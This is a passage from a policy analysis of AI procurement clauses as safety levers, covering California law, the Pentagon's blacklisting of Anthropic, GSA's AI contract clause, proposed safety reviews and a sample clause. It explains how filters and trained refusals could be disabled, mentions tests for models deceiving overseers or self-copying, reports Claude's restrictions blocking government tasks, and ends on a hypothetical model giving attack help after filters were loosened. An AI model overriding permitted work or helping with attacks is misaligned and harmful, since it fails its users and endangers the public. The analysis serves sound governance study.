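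By then California had turned to regulating developers directly. Senate Bill 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of large models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. In September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Governor Newsom signed laws on independent safety reviewers and AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then asked officials to consider placing outside reviewers inside developers' labs and requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which are still proposals. They call for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing both during training and before release, and power to order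 an emergency shutdown.

Regulation of this kind would apply to a developer whether or not it sold anything to the state, so it would still apply when a city bought from a reseller. It would also give cities information that they could not obtain on their own. A city can already ask a vendor to name the developer of its model and attach the developer's published safety framework. California must publish its criteria for independent reviewers by May 2027, and after that a city could ask for a reviewer's report too. The city would then not have to hire an inspector, which most cities with sweatshop bans could not afford. The report's value would depend on who chose and paid the reviewer. A reviewer hired by the developer would have the same reason to be lenient as the commercial auditors hired by clothing brands.

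### Would a safety clause survive in court?

San José could write a clause requiring a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities and let an outsider check the results before the city accepted the model. Because the clause would cover only the model the city was buying, it would be closer to the Boston Harbor agreement, which the Supreme Court upheld, than to Wisconsin's company-wide blacklist in *Gould*.

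It would also help the city to show an interest that a private buyer might share. This is easy for security, because a bank or hospital would also want to know that nobody could tamper with the model behind its records system. It is harder for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because those tests protect the public and don't make a library's chatbot better. A court might still accept them as a sign of a careful supplier, but the city would have to make that argument, ideally in the clause itself.

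California has made its own case harder to argue. Newsom's March order describes public purchasing as one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior". Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) interprets the order as an effort to further regulate AI companies. A company that challenged the certificate could quote both to argue that the state was regulating rather than buying.

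The same order asks for ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Such a rule would resemble Wisconsin's list of labor-law violators. *Gould* is a serious obstacle to excluding a company for breaking a federal law that has its own system of penalties, but it does not prevent California from adding a penalty for breaking the state's own privacy laws.

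State law could be a bigger problem for San José than federal law, as it was for New York. Senate Bill 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk. A clause negotiated in a single contract probably isn't such a rule, but an ordinance that put the clause into every city contract might be, especially if a judge treated contract penalties as regulation, as Justice DeWine did in the Cleveland case. San José would be safer asking for documents the state law already requires developers to publish than setting its own standard for what they must do.

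### Federal preemption and state purchasing

The federal government has no AI safety statute comparable to the labor law in *Gould* or the Burma sanctions in *Crosby*, so a city's clause has little to conflict with for now. But in December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and directing White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt many of them.

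The order said that the draft bill for Congress should not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or state governments' own procurement and use of AI. The procurement exception is a significant concession because it would let a state decide what AI it buys even if it may not regulate what others buy. But the order did not apply the exception to the task force, which could still sue over a purchasing rule that it considered regulation in disguise. The exception also mentions state governments and not cities, although a city could argue that it is part of its state's government for this purpose.

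An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. Only Congress can, or an agency using power that Congress has given it. In his September order, Newsom still complained of "inaction by Congress", and on November 18, 2026, two weeks after the midterm elections, California was proposing stricter rules for developers. If Congress does eventually preempt state AI laws, San José's clause will depend on whether the final text keeps the exception for purchasing and applies it to cities. Without that exception, the city would be in much the same position as Massachusetts was after Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma.

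## The US government's 2026 AI clause: buying power used against suppliers' own limits

California's March 2026 order calls for ways to make AI companies explain how they prevent misuse of their technology. That same month, the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on how the military could use its models. The department turned away a supplier because its standards seemed too strict, whereas North Olmsted had turned suppliers away because theirs seemed too low. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, also proposed terms that would have stopped other AI suppliers from setting similar limits on use.

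### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The two sides negotiated for months without reaching an agreement.

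The government argues that the buyer should choose among lawful uses of AI, just as the police, rather than their uniform supplier, decide which arrests to make. Congress makes the law, and nobody elected Anthropic, while the president and the defense secretary answer for military decisions.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he had some evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court later found Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The court also found that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way overseas.

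Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Legality is also a weak limit on AI because Congress has written few rules for it.

The government's worry about reliability is more convincing than its claim that a supplier may not set limits. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work, and an argument about contract terms halfway through could be dangerous. But Anthropic had put its limits in writing, so the department could plan around them or, like any customer who dislikes the terms, buy from another developer.

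The department went much further when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Officials more typically give that label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to do no business with the company. Under that order, an aircraft maker could not have used Claude even for its own payroll software. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

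### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing the government, and could give no basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

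On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about supply chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. He raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it believed the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

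Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her objection is strong. A buyer needs special powers against a supplier that might hide a defect, because it can't negotiate over a defect it doesn't know about. But the department knew about Anthropic's limits and had spent months negotiating over them.

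After the September ruling, the military and its contractors still could not use Claude for Pentagon work, but Lin's ruling remained in effect for the rest of the government. GSA was offering Claude to agencies for $1 per user, and Anthropic had just extended the deal to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review, including by the full appeals court.

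*Gould*, the Supreme Court case about Wisconsin's blacklist, did not help Anthropic because it stops states from interfering with federal law. The limits on a federal buyer come from the Constitution and Congress's purchasing laws. The two rulings still left the government in roughly the position *Gould* would have left a state. The designation that survived concerns work for the Pentagon, while the order that Lin blocked covered everything a contractor did with Anthropic. Lin blocked the order as retaliation, though, so the similarity to *Gould* may be a coincidence.

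### The first draft of the clause

GSA's contracts are the federal counterpart of the cooperative contracts that cities use. States and cities can also buy technology through some GSA contracts, so a clause that GSA adds can apply to far more purchases than one city's ordinance.

Trump had already signed an executive order in July 2025 that lets agencies buy large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as Claude, only if the models follow "unbiased AI principles". These principles call for truthful answers and ideological neutrality. Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget cover how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22).

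On March 6, 2026, GSA released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that would turn these policies into contract terms. Suppliers would have to use American AI, which the draft defined by citing M-25-22, and provide information for the impact assessments under M-25-21.

The draft also addressed the issue in the Anthropic dispute by giving the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barring the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that Anthropic had objected to a similar condition. The clause would override any conflicting terms of service from the supplier. A reseller would also be responsible for the developer's compliance.

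A developer can make its product refuse a request by training the model to decline, which changes the model's weights, or by putting a filter around the finished model to block certain questions or answers. The draft said that the ban on refusals did not require retraining or any change to the weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) interpreted this to mean that the ban targeted filters and similar guardrails.

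Suppose an agency had asked a chatbot to compile a list of people who attended a protest, and the developer's filter had blocked the request because company policy forbids surveillance. If the request was lawful, the developer would have had to turn the filter off for that agency. If the model had instead declined because of its training, the developer could have argued that it didn't have to change anything, and the agency could have replied that the system was still refusing. The same ban could have covered filters that block help with biological weapons, because federal law does not generally require them and they could therefore count as discretionary.

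### The case against disabling safeguards

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the license the draft's "most egregious" provision. It argued that the government interprets the law loosely and finds loopholes to spy on people, so "all lawful purposes" would offer little protection. EFF also wrote that the ban on refusals would require a company to disable guardrails that might block a government request. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center joined its comments.

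EFF was right about filters, but its summary overstated the ban's effect on trained refusals, because of the exception for weights. The draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to revise the license for a particular order. An agency could therefore have kept a safeguard it valued, but a supplier could not have insisted on one.

Other parts of the March draft could have supported safety. The draft required suppliers to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened a model's guardrails in ways that affected lawful use. Suppliers also had to provide documents such as system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and limits. The government could run its own automated tests at any time, including safety tests, whereas a city that relies on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has only the vendor's description of its tests.

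In the draft, GSA asked suppliers to report weaker safeguards but forbade them to enforce safeguards the government disliked. In both cases GSA wanted the government to decide what a model should refuse, so the two terms are less contradictory than they seem.

The terms on neutrality were harder to apply. A model had to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favor "ideological dogmas", and the only example given of such a dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency ended the contract because a supplier had broken the unbiased AI principles, the supplier would owe reasonable decommissioning costs. Olympia's staff could not agree on which factories were "clean". Federal officials would have had a similar problem with "neutral", but a mistake could cost the supplier far more.

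### The June revision and the companies' objections

GSA postponed the clause and extended the first comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On June 17, GSA published a revised draft with a new title about safeguarding data in LLMs, and took comments until August 3. The official notice is GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

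The revision gave suppliers much of what they had asked for. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, welcomed a narrower license for the government and the replacement of the ban on foreign AI with a review of the risks of foreign ownership (PSC, 2026). The clause would no longer apply where an LLM was incidental to what the agency was buying (Holland & Knight, 2026). Before ending a contract for cause, the government would have to give written notice and time to fix the problem (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

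The revision kept strict data rules and the unbiased AI principles. Under the data rules, as PubKGroup summarized them, the government would own all its data and any custom work, and suppliers could not train models on that data or use it commercially.

GSA added separate duties for LLM developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers, which the main contractor would have to pass down the supply chain. These duties could have bound the model's developer, whereas most of the GovAI Coalition's terms bind only the vendor.

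GSA received more than 75 comments by the deadline, and several large technology companies objected to how it had divided responsibility, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Their main concern was open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open model might never handle government data or deal with the government, so it could not meet the clause's duties and agencies would lose access to its model. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, said it could not take responsibility for models it did not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule. Microsoft also worried about its responsibilities for other companies' open models.

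The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of sales under GSA contracts, made a similar argument for contractors in general. It wrote that contractors who only operate somebody else's LLM cannot guarantee that the model is neutral or force the developer to disclose the model's intermediate steps.

Nvidia wanted less responsibility for the publisher of a model, and Palantir wanted less for the platform that runs it. Each objection is reasonable from the company's position, but if GSA had fully accepted both, nobody might have been answerable for how an open model behaved in a government office. Similarly, uniform dealers and brands had each been able to say the other was responsible when someone asked about a factory.

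The companies reportedly objected mainly over liability, cost and access to open models, while EFF was chiefly concerned with a developer's freedom to refuse harmful requests.

### The version in force

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to include it in new contracts from October 19. They may add it to existing contracts. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause applies when the government buys AI, including document and productivity tools with AI features. It generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

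The license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals probably did not survive in their March form. GSA had already narrowed the license in June, and Will's detailed account of the final version mentions neither term. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) also quotes EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, as saying that the government was "moving in the right direction". She is unlikely to have said this if the clause still plainly required companies to disable their guardrails.

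The clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to another law firm's alert, Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A supplier therefore cannot use its own terms to escape a duty in the clause, such as letting the government test its model.

The table compares the other main terms of the March draft with those now in force.

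| Subject | March draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and accuracy | Follow the unbiased AI principles, including neutrality | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Documents on unbiased AI principles | On request | On request |
| Government data | Limits on who may see or use it | Hosting, support and similar firms may have access only as far as necessary |
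| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Government testing | For bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors | For the same factors |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" costs | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

The data rules now also define "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. A log of an agency's questions to a chatbot could qualify even if no single question was secret.

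The biggest change in wording removed most references to unbiased AI principles. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thought the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the executive order behind the requirement still binds agencies, and the clause still includes documents that suppliers must provide on request and tests for "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry worried that officials could use that phrase to reject a supplier over views they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials still had some room to pressure vendors, but much less than before.

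Suppliers of open models won only part of what they wanted. The main contractor no longer has to pass down the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

### Who has to answer for the model

Nvidia had written in its comments that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. The final clause has no separate category for LLM developers, and the main contractor passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

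This makes sense for protecting data, because a developer that never receives the government's files cannot leak them. It works badly for developers' safety practices. If a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer may have no duties under the clause, even though only the developer knows how it trained the model and which dangerous abilities it tested for. A condition about those practices would have to apply to the model's developer, even when another company runs the model.

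Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, and can show compliance partly through the subcontractors' own attestations. Pittsburgh's experience suggests that such attestations prove little unless someone checks them. The government can at least test the model itself, while a city cannot test the conditions in which a shirt was made. But testing the model reveals little about the developer's own security.

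### What happens when officials change

The clause lets the government choose the tests and does not require it to base a suspension on a failed test. A future administration worried about AI-assisted hacking could use the clause to strengthen safety. It could test every model to see whether it helps with an attack, demand the developer's documentation and suspend any model that failed. But an administration annoyed by a model's refusals could call them ideological and suspend the model under the same sentence of the clause.

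Officials can also change the clause quickly. GSA produced three versions in about seven months without a vote in Congress. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that a class deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into its regulations. North Olmsted's ban faded when a new mayor lost interest. A new president could go further and rewrite the federal clause to penalize the practices it once rewarded.

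Developers may already have drawn a bad lesson from the Anthropic dispute. Anthropic wrote its limits into a contract and enforced them, and the Pentagon treated that as a security risk. A developer that wants military work might set no firm limits, or keep them vague enough to abandon. Pittsburgh's certificate likewise favored dealers who avoided learning about their factories. The lesson is weaker than it might have been, because Anthropic did not give way and Lin's ruling protected its other federal business.

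EFF did not object to the use of buying power for political ends, which it called "time-honored and often appropriate". Advocates of safety conditions can hardly object either, since they also want governments to refuse some suppliers. They have a better argument against the size of the penalty. A government that orders its contractors to avoid a developer goes further than declining to buy the developer's model, because it is trying to change what the developer offers everyone else.

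They could also ask Congress to set the standard, for example by requiring a safety review before agencies buy the most capable models. Officials could still enforce such a law badly, but a new president could not reverse it by rewriting a contract clause.

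## Proposals to make an AI developer's safety practices a condition of sale

Congress has not set a safety test that an AI model must pass before a federal agency buys it. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to create one. The group's president, Brad Carson, wrote that large AI developers should have to pass a government evaluation to win federal contracts. *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026) reports that officials were worried at the time about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could make complex cyberattacks quicker and easier.

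### The review that Carson proposed

Carson's rule would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million in the past 12 months on computing power to train frontier models, the most capable ones. It would also cover frontier developers that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliated companies would count as one, so a developer could not split itself up to avoid the rule. Carson set the threshold for companies rather than models because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and the computing power it uses, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon be out of date. A dollar threshold can also go out of date. If training gets cheaper, a company might build an equally dangerous model for $50 million and not have to submit it.

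The reviewer would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements. Carson wanted CAISI at least to advise on the tests until Congress created a dedicated agency. Tech Policy Press objects that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator. The criticism is fair, but CAISI has less reason to be lenient than an auditor the developer pays. Its bigger weakness is that developers can refuse its tests, though under Carson's proposal refusing would cost them sales.

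The tests would cover cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson also suggested testing whether a model could copy itself, deceive its overseers or automate AI research. Developers would report security incidents even if the model involved had not been released. Carson gave the example of Mythos, which unauthorized users had accessed.

To pass, a developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive a "greenlight for release". Carson didn't say what would earn one. A developer reading the letter could not tell whether a model that could carry out three of ten practice attacks on a computer network would pass. Carson also left open whether the rule was a product condition or a company-wide one. If a developer's older model had passed and its newest had failed, an agency could not tell whether it was allowed to keep buying the older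 one.

The White House did not adopt the idea. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, a law-firm newsletter, explain that Trump's executive order of June 2 created a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web, but the final order only asked companies to submit their models 30 days before release. Carson's contract condition therefore had no compulsory test to build on.

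In August his group published a broader plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in which a federal regulator would set minimum safety standards that could only become stricter.

### Pricing risk and arguing for safety

Buyers may have reasons of their own to prefer safer AI. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that purchasers, insurers, auditors and investors can all push developers toward safety, because uncertainty about AI is a financial risk to them. They calculate the value of an AI investment as

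RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

The risk-adjusted value of a purchase is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the return could vary), and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a city expects chatbot A to save it $1 million, with a standard deviation of $400,000, and chatbot B to save it $900,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If λ is 0.5, A is worth $800,000 and B is worth $850,000, so the city should buy B even though it expects B to save less. If B is more predictable because its developer tested it better, that testing helped the developer make the sale.

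The city can only make this comparison if it knows how risky each product is, which is why Tomei and colleagues want developers to disclose risks in a standard form. The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless the buyer chooses to count it. A bank has little financial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, because others would bear most of the damage. A government would have to deal with any resulting outbreak, so it has more reason to ask for that safeguard.

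Some of the paper's examples are weak. Tomei and colleagues cite the US military's $916 billion budget as a source of buying power, but very little of that money goes to AI developers. They also cite Walmart's influence over its suppliers' labor conditions, although the company's ban on child labor seems to have failed in the Gifford case. Their closest comparison is the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, which clears a medical device faster if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A similar process could work for a minor chatbot update but would suit a new frontier model badly, because the main worry is the model's new capabilities.

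A safety case is a better tool for new AI abilities. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Madalina Nicolai proposed safety cases for government AI purchases in a project that won a prize in a 2024 AI governance course. She argued that governments could ask for them without changing their purchasing frameworks.

For example, a developer might claim that its model won't help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer could show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that filters block such requests. If it relies on filters, it also has to show that nobody can steal the weights. A reviewer can then test the weakest part of the argument, perhaps by hiring experts to get past the filters.

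A safety case doesn't need a fixed passing score, but someone has to decide whether its argument is good enough. Purchasing staff would find a hundred pages on virology even harder to assess than Olympia's staff found factory questionnaires. Most governments would have to rely on CAISI or a similar body to judge safety cases.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) describes the four layers of control they promised. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator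 will assess the safeguards. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. The last column of the table shows what a buyer would still need to know.

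| Deadline | Commitment | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must be finished |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
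| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether all six companies will meet the same standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company will see the results |

Some of the wording is loose. For example, the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

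No federal contract is known to depend on these commitments. The pledges are voluntary, and the published terms set no penalty for breaking them. Agencies could still buy a company's models even if it missed every deadline. The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell other developers' models as well as their own, are not among the six signers.

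An agency could make the accord matter by asking for the auditor's report before it awards a contract. Unlike Los Angeles, which paid for inspections of its clothing suppliers, the agency would not have to pay for an inspection. But the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define independence or specify who may carry out an assessment. A developer could get a favorable report by hiring the firm that helped design its safeguards, or by giving an auditor an assignment so narrow that it leaves out serious risks. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their business ties before they start, explain their methods and submit to outside quality reviews. Her objection is sound, although she runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from such rules.

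### What cybersecurity purchasing rules achieved

The federal government has used contracts to impose cybersecurity practices for years. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines this history for lessons about AI. In 2002 Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for federal information systems. NIST classified the systems as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much damage a breach could do, and required stronger protection for higher-impact systems. Purchasing rules then required suppliers to adopt NIST's security controls.

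At first the Defense Department let suppliers certify their own compliance. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70 percent claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements, so at least 57 percent had made an untrue claim. This is stronger evidence against unchecked certificates than Pittsburgh's audit could provide, because investigators could compare suppliers' claims with their practices.

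The department's next plan, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, was too strict. It would have required most suppliers to undergo an outside audit before they could be awarded a contract. Suppliers complained about the cost, and Frank Kendall, who later became secretary of the Air Force, objected that private auditors would decide who could bid for government work. The department cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Even then, it estimated that a supplier would spend about $37,000 a year on assessment and certification, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. Across those suppliers, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year.

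FedRAMP, a separate program for cloud services, went better. An outside auditor examines a cloud service and reports to both the company and the government, but the government decides whether to authorize the service. Schoemaker thinks FedRAMP succeeded because it needed far fewer audits and left that decision to officials.

There are also few AI developers. If ten of them each needed a $5 million audit every year, the total would be $50 million, just over 1% of the $4 billion a year that the Defense Department's program was expected to cost. Schoemaker recommends auditing individual AI products rather than a company's practices. That would be cheaper, but it would miss much of what matters, such as whether the developer can protect its models' weights. With so few developers, the government could afford to examine the companies too.

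Schoemaker's other recommendations are useful for AI. The government should check risky systems more carefully than harmless ones, require suppliers to report incidents, and train its own buyers before the rules take effect. The Defense Department required suppliers to meet the security standards by 2017 but did not formally require training for its own workforce until 2020. Inspectors later found that staff often skipped the training.

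Schoemaker also observes that companies often extend federal requirements to their commercial business, and that NIST's cybersecurity framework became a "de facto standard" worldwide. Purchasing power only partly explains the framework's spread, since it is voluntary for private companies and many adopted it because it was useful.

Since Schoemaker wrote, the Defense Department has begun to phase in the certification program. Its contracting rule took effect on November 10, 2025, mainly requiring self-assessments at first, with outside certification scheduled to begin for many contracts a year later. False scores have also started to cost suppliers money. In March 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. It had scored itself 104 out of 110, and took almost a year to correct the figure after an outside consultant calculated it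 as minus 142.

### How much developers depend on government sales

A developer that earns little from government contracts can afford to refuse their terms. Anthropic is a useful test because some of its figures are public. In February 2026 it reported revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year. Its Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the February revenue rate.

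The contract covers only part of what governments buy from Anthropic. Civilian agencies, states and cities use its models, often through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. In those cases the buyer pays the cloud company, so the developer may not appear in the contract records. In a share filing, like the one Anthropic made in October 2026, a company has to identify federal sales separately only if they reach 10 percent of revenue.

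The table therefore uses three figures for yearly sales to American governments. The lowest is the Pentagon contract alone. The middle one is a guess that allows for other agencies and resellers. The highest is deliberately extreme, at about three-fifths of the $3.3 billion in federal AI contracts awarded to all suppliers in 2022. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* describes significant growth in federal AI contracts, so even that figure isn't impossible. The columns show how government sales would shrink as a share of Anthropic's total revenue if that revenue had doubled or quadrupled since February.

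| Yearly government sales | Revenue of $14 billion | Revenue of $28 billion | Revenue of $56 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| $2 billion | 14.3% | 7.1% | 3.6% |

The true share is probably a few percent or less. Anthropic said the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars, but most of that loss probably came from contractors and other customers, not from agencies' own orders.

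Low-price federal deals put even less of a developer's revenue directly at stake. If all of the roughly two million federal civilian employees had used Claude at GSA's price of $1 per user, Anthropic would have earned only about $2 million. A developer accepts such a price because it hopes that agencies will come to rely on the model and pay more later, or that other customers will trust a product the government uses. Losing the deal would also mean losing these potential benefits, which are hard to value.

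Developers seem to care about federal work. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology companies were offering the administration ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Whether developers would accept a condition depends on what the government asks for. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from government customers and $14 billion in total. A $5 million audit would be worth accepting to keep those customers. But a six-week delay in releasing a model that would raise total sales by 10 percent would cost the developer about $160 million in sales, more than a year of government business. Purchasing conditions can therefore obtain audits, documents and better security much more easily than long delays.

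An agency's bargaining power also depends on its alternatives. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, and if all of them rejected a condition, the agency would have to drop it or use a less capable model. If even one accepted, the agency could buy from that company, and the others would risk losing business. The Accord helps because six companies have already agreed to hire auditors.

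### A sample clause

A state or federal agency could combine these lessons in a short clause. A lawyer would need to adapt the example below to the laws that govern the agency.

1. *Standard.* Before delivery, the developer tests each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. Schedule A lists the tests, the results that count as a pass, and the security that protects the model's weights. The parties may update Schedule A once a year by agreement.
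2. *Disclosure.* The supplier names the developer and the model version. The developer gives the buyer its test results. It reports a serious safety incident within three days, even if the incident involves an unreleased model, and any change that weakens a safeguard within seven. A supplier that is not the developer must attach the developer's signed agreement to this clause.
3. *Auditor.* The buyer chooses an auditor that has not worked for the developer in the past two years. The developer gives the auditor access to the model, relevant records and staff. The auditor sends its full report to the buyer and the developer at the same time.
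4. *Funding.* The supplier pays 1 percent of the contract price into an audit fund that the buyer controls. Buyers of the same model may share an audit.
5. *Remedies.* The developer has 30 days from the buyer's written notice to correct a breach. After that, the buyer may withhold 10 percent of each payment. It may stop new orders after 60 days and end the contract after 120. If the developer knowingly gave false information, the buyer may end the contract at once.
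6. *Fair treatment.* The buyer gives its reasons in writing, and the supplier may appeal to a reviewer outside the buyer's agency. The buyer may not treat limits on use that the developer disclosed before the award as a breach.

Schedule A would give the auditor a number to measure against, as San Francisco's wage standard did. The signed agreement in the second item binds the developer even when the supplier is a reseller. The last item responds to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would let an agency that dislikes a developer's limits on use choose another supplier, but the agency could not accept the limits and then punish the company for them.

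A small buyer would struggle to fund an audit alone. On a contract of $12 million a year, the fund would collect $120,000. If a full audit cost $1.5 million, paying for one would take 12 or 13 contracts of that size. The planned clothing consortium needed to combine orders for the same reason, but AI buyers have an advantage because one audit can cover a model that all of them use.

### One violation, step by step

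Suppose a state pays a cloud company $1 million a month for a model under this clause. In March, the developer loosens one of the model's filters without telling the state. It does so because customers have complained that the model refuses too many harmless requests. In April, the auditor asks the model for help with the 100 attack tasks listed in Schedule A. The model gives usable help with 18 of them, which exceeds the limit of five.

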